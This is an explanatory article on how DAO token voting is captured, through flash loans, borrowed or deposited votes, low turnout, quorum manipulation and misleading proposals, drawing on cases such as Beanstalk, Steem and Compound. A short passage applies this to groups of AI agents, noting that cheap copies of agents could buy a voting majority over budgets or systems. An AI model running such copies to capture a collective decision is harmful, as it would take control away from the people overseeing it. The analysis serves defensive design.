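# How collective governance among autonomous agents gets captured

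## How a token vote becomes an action

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in software on a blockchain and changes both by its members' votes. When a vote passes, the software carries out the result. The first on the Ethereum blockchain, The DAO, dates from 2016. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a 2024 computer security survey by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, puts the combined funds of DAOs at more than $30 billion. In most DAOs, votes come with a token that anyone can buy. Outsiders have repeatedly bought, borrowed or rented enough tokens to win a ballot and take the money, or have won because hardly anyone else voted. Some designers now want groups of AI agents (programs built on language models that plan and act through tools) to make decisions by vote as well, and DAOs offer a ten-year record of how such votes go wrong.

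A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. They add entries in batches, called blocks, under a procedure that stops any one operator from rewriting earlier entries. Ethereum adds a block roughly every twelve seconds, and its ledger stores programs, called smart contracts, as well as payments. A smart contract can hold money and pays it out only under the conditions in its code.

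A DAO's treasury sits in a smart contract. According to *What is a DAO?*, the Ethereum website's introduction for newcomers, nobody can spend the money without the group's approval or change the rules except by a vote. This attracts members, but it also lets whoever wins the vote spend the money and change the rules.

It is hard to decide who gets to vote because a blockchain records addresses, and one person can open any number of them. If each address had one vote, one party could pose as many voters, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Most DAOs therefore count governance tokens, usually at one vote per token. They give some to early users, reserve others for developers and investors, and let everyone trade them afterwards, much like company shares. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) credits blockchain voting with fixing some old problems with shareholder ballots, such as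 uncounted votes and confusion over who owns lent shares, but calls token voting "no panacea". *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) lists vote selling and the outsized weight of wealthy holders among the consequences of tradable votes.

### One proposal from start to finish

Uniswap, a service for exchanging tokens, has a large DAO with fairly typical rules. In November 2025 its developer and its foundation jointly proposed UNIfication, which would divert part of the trading fees to destroying units of UNI, the governance token.

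Uniswap's *Governance Process*, in its April 2026 version, calls for at least seven days of forum discussion, then a free five-day poll in which a proposal needs 10 million UNI in support. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that the software often enforces only the final on-chain vote, which leaves earlier steps like these as customs.

An address needs 1 million UNI in votes to submit a proposal for a binding Uniswap vote. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, the manual for a widely used set of voting contracts, describes a proposal as a sequence of actions for the contract to perform and a description that people can read. The contract performs the actions even if the description is misleading, so the websites where Uniswap's members vote now simulate what each proposal would do.

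Other DAOs have looser or stricter rules about who can make a proposal. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, read the contracts and documentation of 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 19 of them only holders above a threshold could propose, in 13 only trusted people could, and in two anyone could. Most DAOs with a threshold also require the proposer to stay above it until the change takes effect. If the proposer sells too many tokens before then, others can cancel the proposal.

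After a delay, which is two days at Uniswap, the contract takes a snapshot of token balances and uses it to fix each voter's weight. Tokens bought later carry no vote on this proposal, and a holder can't vote and then pass the tokens to a friend to vote again. Where a DAO uses a snapshot, it also hinders voting with briefly borrowed tokens. In many DAOs, a token counts only if its owner has already delegated its vote, either to someone else or to themselves. The delay is the last chance for inattentive holders to delegate. Eleven of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined wait between one and seven days, while eight open the vote immediately or in the next block, which leaves these holders no time.

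Voting at Uniswap lasts seven days. Everyone can watch the running total, and nobody can take back a vote once it is on the blockchain.

When the voting period ends, the contract checks that more votes were cast for the proposal than against it, and that the proposal reached its quorum, the minimum number of votes that makes it valid. Uniswap requires 40 million UNI in favour, which it elsewhere gives as 4% of the tokens. OpenZeppelin describes 4% as the usual setting, and its standard counting module counts abstentions towards the quorum but not votes against. If nobody votes against a proposal, holders of 4% of the tokens can therefore make a decision that binds all the other holders. Some DAOs require more than a bare majority; Aave, a lending service, requires a lead of 80,000 votes.

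The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025) gave the result on 25 December as more than 125 million UNI in favour and 742 against. The votes in favour were three times the quorum but only about an eighth of the billion tokens that the 4% figure implies, so even a popular and well-advertised proposal left most of the votes unused.

A passed proposal then enters the timelock, a compulsory wait that lasts two days at Uniswap. After the wait, anyone may trigger the proposal. In OpenZeppelin's design, the timelock contract holds the funds, so no payment can skip the wait. The wait's stated purpose is to let users who dislike a decision withdraw their assets before it takes effect. Among the DAOs with on-chain voting that Pahari and colleagues studied, nine had no wait and the others had waits of one to three days.

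In 38 of the 48 DAOs, the proposer, a designated veto holder, or both can cancel a proposal at any time before it is executed. Aave has cancelled nine proposals that had already passed. If nobody cancels the proposal, execution involves no judgement. The person who triggers it cannot amend the result, and the contract processes the removal of the whole treasury the same way as a grant to a software team.

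### Votes that signers carry out

Half of the 48 DAOs vote on-chain, as described above. The other 24 vote off-chain, on a website named Snapshot (not to be confused with the balance snapshot). Members sign their votes with the same wallets that hold their tokens, but the votes are not recorded on the blockchain and are free to cast.

Voting on-chain carries a transaction fee, which can exceed anything a holder with a few dollars' worth of tokens stands to gain. Uniswap holds both free polls and binding on-chain votes. Pahari and colleagues found that more people take part in the polls, but far more tokens are used in the binding votes. Large holders participate mainly when the vote is binding.

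The result of an off-chain vote doesn't move money by itself. It is nearly always carried out through a multisig, a wallet that acts only when a set number of its keyholders sign. The Ethereum website describes a typical multisig as having 5 to 20 active members, who are trusted and usually known by name. The vote is formally only advice to them, so they can refuse to execute a theft approved by a purchased majority, but they can also refuse a decision that the voters really want. With on-chain voting, no keyholder can block a decision the voters want, but a malicious proposal that satisfies the rules executes like any other.

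Two of the off-chain DAOs, CoW Protocol and SuperRare, use optimistic certification to limit the signers' discretion. Anyone can put down a deposit and declare the result of a vote, which stands unless someone else puts down a deposit to challenge it. If there is a challenge, the holders of a different organisation's token decide who is right, and the loser forfeits their deposit. This takes power away from a handful of signers, but it makes the DAO depend on outside token holders, whose votes can also be bought.

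### What counts as capture

Capture means that a party controls a collective decision and uses it for its own ends against the other members, whether or not it breaks a rule. In most of the cases, nobody broke one. Pranav Garimidi, Scott Duke Kominers and Tim Roughgarden define a governance attack similarly in *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, published by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm. The attacker acquires votes legitimately, for instance on the open market, and then uses them to manipulate the protocol for private benefit. They argue that cryptography is no defence because the attacker does only what the protocol allows.

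The theft that made DAOs famous exploited a software bug and involved no vote. In June 2016 an attacker used a loophole in The DAO's code to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about $50 million. Better code would have prevented the loss. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the ledger to undo it.

A majority can also outvote a minority without capturing the organization. DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve it and return its treasury, which was worth more than all its governance tokens combined. Members who wanted the project to continue lost the vote but received as much per token as the winners. Feichtinger and colleagues don't class this as an attack because the payout was proportional, but they would have if the majority had kept the money for itself.

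Plenty of real votes fall between these two. In mid-2024 a large holder known as Humpy pushed a proposal through Compound, a lending service, and *Slaying the Dragon* records that the community widely saw it as an attack. A few weeks later, an a16z crypto podcast still began by discussing whether that was the right label. Motives are hard to infer from a ledger. The a16z crypto article calls this the "indistinguishability problem", because people who want to build up a project and people who want to loot it both buy large quantities of tokens at rising prices, and their purchases look the same in the market. It is more practical to ask who gained, and whether the other members shared in the gain, than to ask what the buyer intended, though the answer often comes after the vote.

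### What a majority costs and what it controls

If a market cannot screen out attackers, a DAO has to make attacks unprofitable. The framework in the a16z crypto article comes down to a subtraction:

*attacker's profit = value of the attack − cost of acquiring the votes − cost of executing the attack*

On this account, a DAO is secure when the result is negative. Designers can achieve this by restricting what a vote can do, or by making votes harder to acquire or use. Each of these also makes governing harder for honest members.

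The tokens needed to control a DAO can cost far less than the assets it governs. Suppose a DAO has issued one billion tokens that trade at $0.001 each, its quorum is 4%, and a vote governs $2 million in assets. A quorum is 40 million tokens, worth $40,000, or one-fiftieth of the assets. Even a buyer who needed more than half of all the tokens would pay only a little over $500,000 at the quoted price, about a quarter of what the vote governs. The DAO's own tokens would collapse in value in a theft, but at least half of the $2 million must be in other assets, because all the tokens together are worth only $1 million.

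The $40,000 figure assumes, among other things, that nobody votes against the attacker, so it is not the actual price of an attack. Across the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured in March 2024, recent votes drew an average of 5% of the token supply. If 5% of the invented DAO's supply voted against the attacker, the attacker would need more than 50 million tokens, or $50,000. A well-publicised warning might bring out many more opposing votes.

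Buying tokens also raises their price, so somebody who wants 40 million of them will have to pay more than the quoted price for most of them. Feichtinger and colleagues compared the tokens on sale at the two largest Ethereum exchanges with the votes an attacker would have to beat. Across 26 DAOs, the supply on those exchanges never exceeded the votes that holders had assigned to delegates, and it exceeded the average turnout in only two. They call their supply figures a lower bound because they could not count tokens on centralised exchanges. Even so, multiplying the number of tokens needed by the quoted price probably understates the cost of an attack on most of these DAOs. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a theoretical model that its authors checked against voting data, similarly suggests that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth, but less so where the token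 is hard to trade.

The attacker still owns the tokens after the vote and can sell them. If the price holds, the sale recovers most of the $40,000, less trading fees. If news of the attack destroys the price, the attacker loses the full $40,000. Even that loss would hardly matter in the invented case, because with $2 million at stake, the attacker would break even at a 2% chance of success. If the tokens cost $500,000 instead, the break-even chance would be 25%. Borrowing the tokens avoids the price risk, but the attacker has to pay interest and usually post collateral.

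The value of the attack is uncertain too. A DAO may cap what one proposal can spend, or hold a treasury that consists mostly of its own tokens, as several of the 26 did. An attacker can also gain more than the treasury holds. *Slaying the Dragon* describes a trader who bets that the token's price will fall and then votes for something harmful to make it fall. The comparison can therefore identify DAOs where an attack might be profitable, but it can't establish what an attack would cost.

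### The 28 recorded incidents

The survey by Feichtinger and colleagues is the broadest source on what attackers have actually done. They searched papers, audits, news reports and social media, and asked experts in the field. They found 28 incidents between 2016 and early 2024 and sorted them by method. The counts below add up to more than 28 because some incidents belong in more than one row.

| Category | What the attacker does | Incidents |
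|---|---|---|
| Bribing | Pays holders or delegates for their votes, or rents votes without acquiring the tokens | 4 |
| Token control | Buys or borrows tokens, or uses a large existing holding | 14 |
| Human-computer interaction | Exploits voting websites, misleading proposals or inattentive voters | 9 |
| Code and protocol vulnerability | Exploits a flaw in the voting software or in a system connected to it | 9 |

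The 28 incidents comprise 17 successful attacks, seven failed ones, two standing opportunities for vote buying or influence, and two apparent accidents. One of the apparent accidents was a bug in the voting website Tally that recorded votes against a proposal as votes in favour for almost four months in 2021. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that it changed a result. Losses ranged from $16,000 to $182 million. The list probably misses less visible cases, since an attacker who gathers tokens slowly through many addresses looks like a healthy spread of small holders.

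Eight incidents combined several methods. In one, in May 2023, an attacker bought tokens in Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of payments, and submitted a proposal that closely resembled an earlier, accepted one. After members approved it, the attacker replaced its code with code that released the DAO's own tokens, and about $2 million was lost. The attacker did not need a majority of the tokens, because the members supplied the votes. The rules did not require the code that ran to match the code members had approved, and no safeguard stopped the attack.

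Professional auditors would have missed most of these incidents. The survey classified 19 of the 28 as involving no flaw in code, yet the critical weaknesses that auditors had reported in DAOs were almost all code flaws. Feichtinger and colleagues caution that they list only ten such audits, though audits that found nothing critical also focused on code. An auditor can test whether a contract counts votes correctly, but whether a majority is cheap to buy depends on token prices, turnout and the size of the treasury, all of which change after the audit. Still, Pahari and colleagues later judged that different governance rules would have prevented 16 of the 28 incidents.

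A group of AI agents that decides by vote can have the same weakness even if its software has no bugs. If each agent has one vote, the cost of a majority is the cost of running or influencing enough agents, and copies of a program are cheap. The decision may control a budget, a codebase or access to other systems worth far more than the majority costs. This is an inference from how DAOs work, and it depends on who may add agents to the group and whether anyone can stop a decision before it takes effect.

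## Borrowed voting power

Giving more votes to people who own more makes sense if they also bear more of the consequences. A holder of 1,000 tokens at $1 each who votes for something that halves the price loses $500. Someone who borrowed the 1,000 tokens owes 1,000 tokens whatever their price, so they return them after the vote and the lender takes the $500 loss. A borrower who sells the tokens before the price falls and buys them back afterwards even makes $500, less interest and fees.

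### Empty voting in companies

Companies had this problem before DAOs existed. Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, introduced the term "empty voting" for holding more votes than one's economic stake. They listed over twenty confirmed or rumoured cases in which votes were separated from ownership, almost all since 2002 and many involving hedge funds. They could not say how common the practice was, because disclosure rules mostly did not require investors to report it.

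A standard share loan gives the borrower the vote, while the lender keeps the dividends and the price risk. Companies give the vote to whoever holds the shares on a record date, typically a month or so before the meeting, so a borrower needs them only around that date. Hu and Black cite a typical borrowing cost of 0.15% a year. At that rate, borrowing $10 million of shares for a week would cost less than $300, though the borrower must also post collateral.

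In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners wanted to break up the property company British Land and held about 1% of its shares. Just before the record date, Laxey borrowed almost 42 million more, which let it vote over 9% of the company's shares. Hermes, a fund manager known for championing good corporate governance, had unwittingly lent some of them, and it apologised.

Laxey at least owned some shares, so it stood to gain or lose with the other holders. In Hong Kong in 2006, the borrowers apparently profited from a fall in the share price. Henderson Land had offered to buy out the minority shareholders of its affiliate Henderson Investment. Most of them supported the deal, but votes from about 2.5% of all the shares could block it. Holders of 2.7% voted against it, and the share price fell 17% the day after the result. From press reports, Hu and Black concluded that one or more hedge funds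 had borrowed shares, voted the deal down and bet that the price would fall.

### Steem and its customers' deposits

In the March 2020 takeover of the Steem blockchain, cryptocurrency exchanges voted with coins that their customers had deposited, so they needed no formal loan. The customers bore the price risk.

Steem is a blockchain that hosts social media applications. Its coin holders elect 20 block producers, who run the servers and can change the rules if 17 of them agree. To vote, holders must stake their coins, which locks them. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, by Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, explains that each holder can vote for up to 30 candidates and that each one receives the holder's full weight. A united bloc with 60 units of stake can therefore give 60 to each of 20 candidates and win every seat, because opponents with 40 units can give each of theirs only 40.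 On the rival blockchain TRON, voters must divide their weight among candidates. Under that rule, the opponents could put 10 units behind each of four candidates. The bloc could not match that for 17 candidates, so the opponents would win four seats, enough to block a rule change.

Steemit Inc., the company that launched Steem, held about 20% of the coins and had promised not to vote with them. In February 2020 TRON's founder, Justin Sun, bought the company without any agreement on how the coins would be used. In response, the block producers disabled those coins' votes. On 2 March newcomers replaced all 20 producers within an hour.

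*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the election from the ledger and found eight accounts that had cast identical votes through the same proxy. They included the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex and three of the accounts that the producers had restricted. The Block's *Tron takeover?* put the three exchanges' combined stake at over 42 million. The number of top voters needed to make up half of the voting weight fell from 49 before the takeover to two on the day it happened.

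Staking the deposits also locked them. Steem normally released staked coins over 13 weeks, and Steemit had to plan an emergency change so that customers could withdraw their money sooner. Locking is supposed to make voters live with what they decide, but here the coins belonged to people who had not cast the votes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called the episode a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges give holders convenience and take their votes. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, replied that the company had thought the vote was for a routine upgrade and had not been paid.

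Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes, and Poloniex followed about two and a half months later. The withdrawals did not undo the takeover, because the new producers had immediately restored the voting power of Steemit's own coins. A group that holds a majority for only an hour can therefore keep control if it uses that time to change who can vote.

Nobody emptied a treasury in this dispute. Steemit called the earlier restriction "criminal" because the producers had disabled property that Sun had paid for. Whichever side had the better claim to that stake, much of the voting power that overturned the restriction came from coins that belonged to neither side.

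The old producers and many users left. On 20 March they launched Hive, a copy of the Steem ledger without Steemit's original coins. Li and Xu's team found that after the split, voting weight was more widely spread on Hive than on Steem, but less widely spread on both than before the takeover. Later in 2020 Hive made newly staked coins wait 30 days before they counted in governance votes. *Hive Hardfork 24*, by the project's official account, hiveio, described the delay as a safeguard against attacks with funds stored on exchanges. Under that rule, coins staked on 2 March would have carried no votes until April.

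### Two votes with flash loans

A flash loan briefly gives someone with hardly any money the kind of voting power the exchanges had from the millions of coins in their care. The borrower posts no collateral but must repay the loan within the same blockchain transaction. A transaction takes effect either completely or not at all, so if the repayment fails, the loan is undone too. The lender therefore runs no risk of default and can lend millions to a stranger for a small fee. An attacker who can vote with the borrowed tokens pays only that fee and has no exposure to the token's price.

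*The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (February 2020) described how an attacker could use a flash loan to capture MakerDAO, which issues DAI, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. By the paper's estimate, the attacker could have taken $500 million in collateral and created unlimited DAI.

Eight months later a voter did use a flash loan at MakerDAO, for a much smaller purpose. B.Protocol, a start-up, wanted permission to read MakerDAO's price data for ether, Ethereum's currency. CoinDesk reported that on 26 October B.Protocol borrowed 13,000 MKR, MakerDAO's governance token, worth about $7 million, and voted with them to get the decision sooner. One member of MakerDAO's forum quoted a fee of 0.09% for a large lender. At that rate, borrowing $7 million would cost about $6,300.

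The proposal might have passed anyway, according to MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020), and nobody reported a loss. In the forum thread *Flash Loans and securing the Maker Protocol*, B.Protocol's founder wrote that the aim was to start a technical discussion, and regretted not warning MakerDAO privately. B.Protocol got what it wanted, but this hardly counts as capture without evidence that the other members were harmed.

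The loan worked because MakerDAO allowed a voter to deposit tokens, vote and withdraw them within one block. Its members quickly raised the wait between approval and execution from 12 hours to 72. They also switched off two emergency powers, one to freeze price data and one to halt forced sales of collateral, so that an attacker couldn't use them. According to the forum thread, this also meant that honest voters could no longer use them in a market crash. In December MakerDAO proposed a new voting contract that would release deposited tokens only in a later block, and it planned to restore both powers once that protection was in place.

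Beanstalk, another project with a token meant to hold a stable value, had no such protection. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion and used it to gain the two-thirds majority that Beanstalk required for an emergency decision. The new balance counted as votes at once, and the emergency rule let a two-thirds majority execute a proposal immediately. The attacker had presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but it transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, who repaid the loan in the same transaction.

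Feichtinger and colleagues, whose survey covers the attack on Beanstalk, put the damage to Beanstalk and its users at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at around $76 million. A DAO that estimates its exposure only from what an attacker could gain may therefore underestimate it.

Beanstalk had a waiting period, but it came before the attack's majority existed. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-hour wait between a proposal's submission and its emergency execution. Members had a day to notice the proposal, but no time to respond once it had a majority. At MakerDAO in 2020, a harmful proposal passed with a flash loan would still have had to wait 12 hours before taking effect. The Beanstalk attack succeeded, and the project afterwards added a multisig so that people would have to approve what the code did.

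### What a balance snapshot stops

A snapshot of token balances from the end of an earlier block would have given the Beanstalk attacker no votes. Flash-loaned tokens are back with the lender by the end of each block, so the borrower's recorded balance is zero however large the loan. Wango and colleagues call Beanstalk's voting "snapshot-based", but they also note that it gave new tokens voting power immediately, so it lacked this protection.

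In *Common Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the security firm Sigma Prime, Dotcom recommends using balances from several blocks. One party can sometimes control several blocks in a row, which weakens the assumption that a borrowed position cannot last beyond one block.

Against anyone who can hold tokens for longer, a single snapshot does much less:

| Source of the votes | What the voter puts up | Who bears a later fall in price | Does a balance snapshot stop it? |
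|---|---|---|---|
| Flash loan | A fee | The lender | Yes, if it uses an earlier block |
| Loan against collateral | Collateral and interest | The lender | Only if the loan starts after the snapshot |
| Purchase | The full price | The buyer, until resale | Only if the purchase comes after the snapshot |
| Customers' deposits | Nothing of its own | The customers | No, if the deposits were there at the snapshot |

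A snapshot is the blockchain equivalent of a company's record date, which borrowers exploited in the British Land and Henderson cases. The legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel had argued that someone who buys shares the day before an election and sells them the day after still bears the gain or loss from the result. Hu and Black replied that the buyer can sell soon after the record date, weeks before anyone knows the result, and still vote. The same is true of a token holder who sells after the snapshot, unless the DAO has another rule, such as requiring a proposer to keep a minimum balance.

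The snapshot does add a need for capital, because the collateral stays with the lender for the length of the loan. The interest may be trivial. At an assumed 10% a year, borrowing $10 million of tokens for two days would cost about $5,500. But fewer people can put up millions in collateral than can pay a flash-loan fee, and a loan that lasts for days is visible on the ledger. Feichtinger and colleagues report that in early 2022 Justin Sun apparently borrowed a large amount of MKR to sway a MakerDAO vote, then returned it without voting after others noticed. Days later, a similar attempt with borrowed tokens failed at Compound, the lending service. Other members' attention mattered in the MakerDAO case because a snapshot would have counted the borrowed tokens like any others.

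Snapshots can also protect a community from an attacker who buys tokens late. In November 2023 an attacker bought a majority of the votes at Indexed Finance, a portfolio management project. Members had already begun voting on a defensive proposal, so the new tokens counted in the vote on the attacker's own proposal but not in the vote on the defensive one. The same rule can hurt defenders, because members who discover a malicious proposal after its snapshot cannot buy more tokens to vote it down.

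Participants on MakerDAO's forum discussed going further and locking voters' tokens for a day or a week. Borrowers would then pay more interest and, if they had sold other assets to buy tokens, be exposed to price changes. One participant worried that honest holders would vote less if they could not sell, and nobody knew how long a lock had to be to deter borrowing. MakerDAO chose to fix flash loans first, which a one-block lock was enough to stop.

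### Time-weighted snapshots

Wango and colleagues propose taking many snapshots and counting some more heavily than others. If an address held *t₀* tokens at the first snapshot, *t₁* at the second and so on, and the DAO gives each snapshot a weight *w*, then:

*voting power = w₀t₀ + w₁t₁ + … + wₘtₘ*

Suppose a DAO takes five weekly snapshots and weights them 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, from oldest to newest. A member who held 100 tokens throughout has 100 votes. To match that, a borrower must either hold 2,000 tokens at the newest snapshot or keep a smaller loan going for weeks. A short loan therefore gives the borrower far less voting power than it would under a single snapshot.

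Time-weighting reduces an honest newcomer's votes in the same way. Someone who buys 100 tokens just before the newest snapshot has 5 votes. If they keep the tokens, they will have 15 votes a week later, then 30, then 60, and the full 100 only when all five snapshots include them. Until then they bear the whole price risk with a fraction of the votes, which is the reverse of empty voting. The paper acknowledges that time-weighting can deter new investors and entrench old holders whose interests no longer match the DAO's. Time-weighting also offers little protection to a new DAO, where nobody has held tokens for long.

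The paper proposes adjustable weights, so that a DAO can favour recent balances when it wants to encourage trading. But favouring recent balances would give more voting power to recent borrowers as well as recent buyers. Either the community or a third party would set the weights, and whoever sets them can decide whose votes count.

Nobody has shown how the scheme would perform in practice. Wango and colleagues reason through past attacks but do not test the formula on real votes, leaving data and experiments to future work. The weights in one of their examples add up to 1.2, so a long-standing holder of 100 tokens would have 120 votes, and a quorum set in tokens would be easier to reach than intended. Storage grows with the number of snapshots times the number of addresses. Compound's token is held by around 290,000 addresses, so 30 snapshots would mean up to 8.7 million recorded balances.

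Even a well-chosen set of weights would measure only how long an address has held tokens, which is weak evidence of who bears the risk. An exchange that has held its customers' coins for years would vote with nearly full weight. Hive's 30-day rule handles exchanges better because the 30 days start when coins are staked for voting, however long the exchange has held them.

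## Low turnout, quorums and late votes

To win a DAO vote, an attacker only has to outvote the members who take part, and most members don't vote. The fewer tokens other members cast, the fewer the attacker has to borrow or buy.

### Why small holders abstain

A holder who thinks only about money should vote if:

*chance of deciding the result × value of the result to the holder > cost of voting*

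*On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) puts the average fee for casting a vote at the lending service Compound at $7.88. Suppose someone holds $500 of tokens and expects a bad proposal to cut their price by a tenth. This holder has $50 at stake and needs about a 16% chance of deciding the result to cover the fee. Somebody with $5 million of tokens pays the same fee to protect $500,000, so a chance of two in 100,000 is enough. These figures leave out the time it takes to read a technical proposal, which can easily be worth more than the fee.

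Many people with almost no tokens vote anyway. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023), a study of 21 DAOs, found that 47% of the votes cast at Uniswap, where a proposal needs 40 million tokens, carried the weight of less than one. The researchers suspect that some DAO activity comes from people hoping to qualify for free tokens, which projects sometimes give to active users. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) found that 18% of votes at Compound had no weight because the voters had no delegated tokens. A large number of voters is therefore weak evidence that a DAO is hard to capture.

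Removing the fee helps only partly. More people vote in Uniswap's free polls than in its binding votes, but they vote with far fewer tokens in total. The polls are also only advisory, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the fee. Even when voting is free, voters need time to read up on proposals, so some designers want AI agents to do the reading.

### How low turnout is

Published turnout figures for the same DAO can differ by a factor of four or more, depending on which tokens are included in the total. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, measured turnout as a share of all tokens in existence. Feichtinger's team used only the tokens that holders had delegated, to themselves or to others. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) used tokens in circulation, which exclude those not yet released.

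| Turnout measured as a share of | DAO and period | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Aave, 2020–2022 | 3.2% |
| All tokens | Uniswap, 2020–2022 | 4.6% |
| All tokens | Lido, 2020–2022 | 5.6% |
| All tokens | Compound, 2020–2022 | 7.7% |
| Circulating tokens | Compound and Uniswap, published 2022 | Under 15% |
| Delegated tokens | Uniswap, to January 2023 | 20.9% |
| Delegated tokens | Compound, to January 2023 | 32.2% |
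| Addresses holding tokens | Compound's Proposal 289, July 2024 | About 0.02% |

Uniswap's turnout is 4.6% of all tokens but 20.9% of delegated tokens, because most holders never delegate. The second figure shows how much of their voting power delegates use, but the first is more useful for judging how many votes an attacker must beat, because undelegated tokens can't vote.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines why so many tokens go unused in votes. In September 2025, in the 36 DAOs that require holders to register or delegate before voting, on average only 21% of outstanding tokens were eligible to vote. Outstanding tokens exclude those in the DAO's own treasury and those still locked up for staff or investors. Many of the rest were on exchanges or in lending services, which in 14 of the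 36 DAOs held more tokens than were registered to vote. Letting exchanges vote would raise turnout, but they would be voting with their customers' tokens, as happened at Steem. When Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, it withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake.

*Slaying the Dragon* cites an average participation rate of 6.3% for DAOs, compared with 70–80% for traditional corporations. If the DAO figure includes treasury and locked tokens, it somewhat exaggerates the gap, but the gap would still be large without them.

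ENS, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, tried to raise participation by making people choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens. Feichtinger's team found that about 60% of ENS token holders were represented in an average vote, either directly or through a delegate. But many of those holders have few tokens, and the registration data from September 2025 imply that only about 11% of ENS's outstanding tokens could be used to vote.

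Low turnout doesn't always make a majority cheap to buy. Falk and colleagues found that three or four voters could usually decide a vote at the four DAOs they studied, but an outsider would have had to spend a great deal to change most results because the tokens were expensive. Changing a result costs less when the token price falls.

### The quorum dilemma

A quorum is supposed to stop a handful of voters from deciding for everyone. If it counts only votes in favour, as Compound's does, an attacker needs:

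*votes needed = the quorum, or one more than the votes against, whichever is larger*

A quorum matters most when members aren't paying attention and few votes are cast against an attacker's proposal. Compound's quorum is 400,000 votes, so an attacker facing only 50,000 votes against still needs 400,000 in favor, and halving the quorum would halve that number. The quorum makes no difference if there are 600,000 votes against, because the attacker then needs more than 600,000 to win.

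But inattentive members also fail to support proposals they have no objection to. Lido, a service for earning interest on ether, had a quorum of 5% of tokens when its average turnout was 5.6%. In September 2025 Compound's members voted on a resubmitted plan to earn income from idle treasury tokens. Tally (2025) recorded 407,110 votes in favour and none against, but the proposal would have missed its quorum and failed if 7,111 of those votes had not been cast.

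Some DAOs have responded by proposing lower quorums. Scroll, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, considered a temporary cut. One argument in its forum thread, *[RFC] Emergency Quorum Adjustment*, was that security was never at risk because the required level of approval stayed the same. That is true only if enough opponents vote, because a proposal also meets the approval requirement when its only voter supports it.

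Arbitrum, a similar network, has unusually active delegates. According to *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, over 70% of delegated tokens were active at times in 2025, against about 30% at the next most active DAO. Even so, a proposal to cut the quorum for constitutional changes from 5% to 4.5% of eligible tokens appeared in 2025 on Goverland, a voting website. The later DVP proposal would tie the quorum to the number of delegated tokens, within a minimum and a maximum. This would keep the quorum reachable when few people delegate and raise it when more do. The proposal warns that the change could increase the influence of large delegates.

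Polkadot, another blockchain, gradually lowers the turnout and approval a proposal needs to pass. According to *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026), a proposal can pass early only with high turnout and strong approval, but over 28 days the turnout requirement falls to zero and the approval requirement to a simple majority. Uncontroversial proposals can therefore pass eventually even if few people vote, and opponents of a proposal with little support have four weeks to notice it. By the end of that period, such a proposal fails only if enough opponents have voted.

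Abracadabra, which issued a token called MIM that was meant to be worth one dollar, faced the quorum dilemma when it tried to shut down. In late September 2026 its managers asked members to approve closing the protocol and paying MIM holders about four cents on the dollar. The vote drew just over 100 million SPELL, the governance token, well short of the 3 billion quorum. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, reports that the managers held a second vote in October with a quorum of 300 million.

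Only about 1 billion SPELL existed by then, so no proposal could have reached the quorum of 3 billion. The former team members who could correct the setting on the voting website were unreachable, so the managers wrote a new quorum into the same proposal that needed it to pass. The website still lists the proposal as rejected.

Two addresses voted. The proposal's author cast 100 million SPELL, having bought nearly all of it with money that came mostly from a wallet labelled as Abracadabra's treasury. The other 296 million came from that wallet. Without the treasury's votes, the proposal would have missed even the reduced quorum. Companies, by contrast, don't vote the shares they own in themselves, because managers could use them to outvote the shareholders.

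Critics had called the first attempt "treasury looting", and Harrison notes almost $9 million of unexplained outflows in June and July. The managers haven't been shown to have profited from the closure, so this may not be capture. But it does show that a quorum does little to protect members if the people proposing a decision can also change the quorum and vote with the common funds.

### Compound's Proposal 289

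At Compound in 2024, a proposal easily met its quorum and overcame substantial opposition because most of its support arrived just before voting closed.

In May a little-known delegate asked Compound's DAO to invest 92,000 COMP, its governance token, in goldCOMP, a fund run by a group called the Golden Boys. The group's leader was Humpy, the large holder whose motives Compound's members argued about all summer. Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that five wallets had delegated more than 228,000 COMP to the proposer a few days earlier. The group then controlled 325,333 votes, about 81% of the quorum. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin warned members of a possible attack, and 88% of nearly 807,000 votes opposed the proposal. Humpy announced its cancellation.

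The Golden Boys tried again on 15 July. Wintermute, a trading firm, pointed out that only the group's multisig could withdraw the invested tokens, and that the multisig would also get the tokens' votes. Winning would therefore have given the group more votes in later ballots. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records 118,530 votes in favour and 578,660 against.

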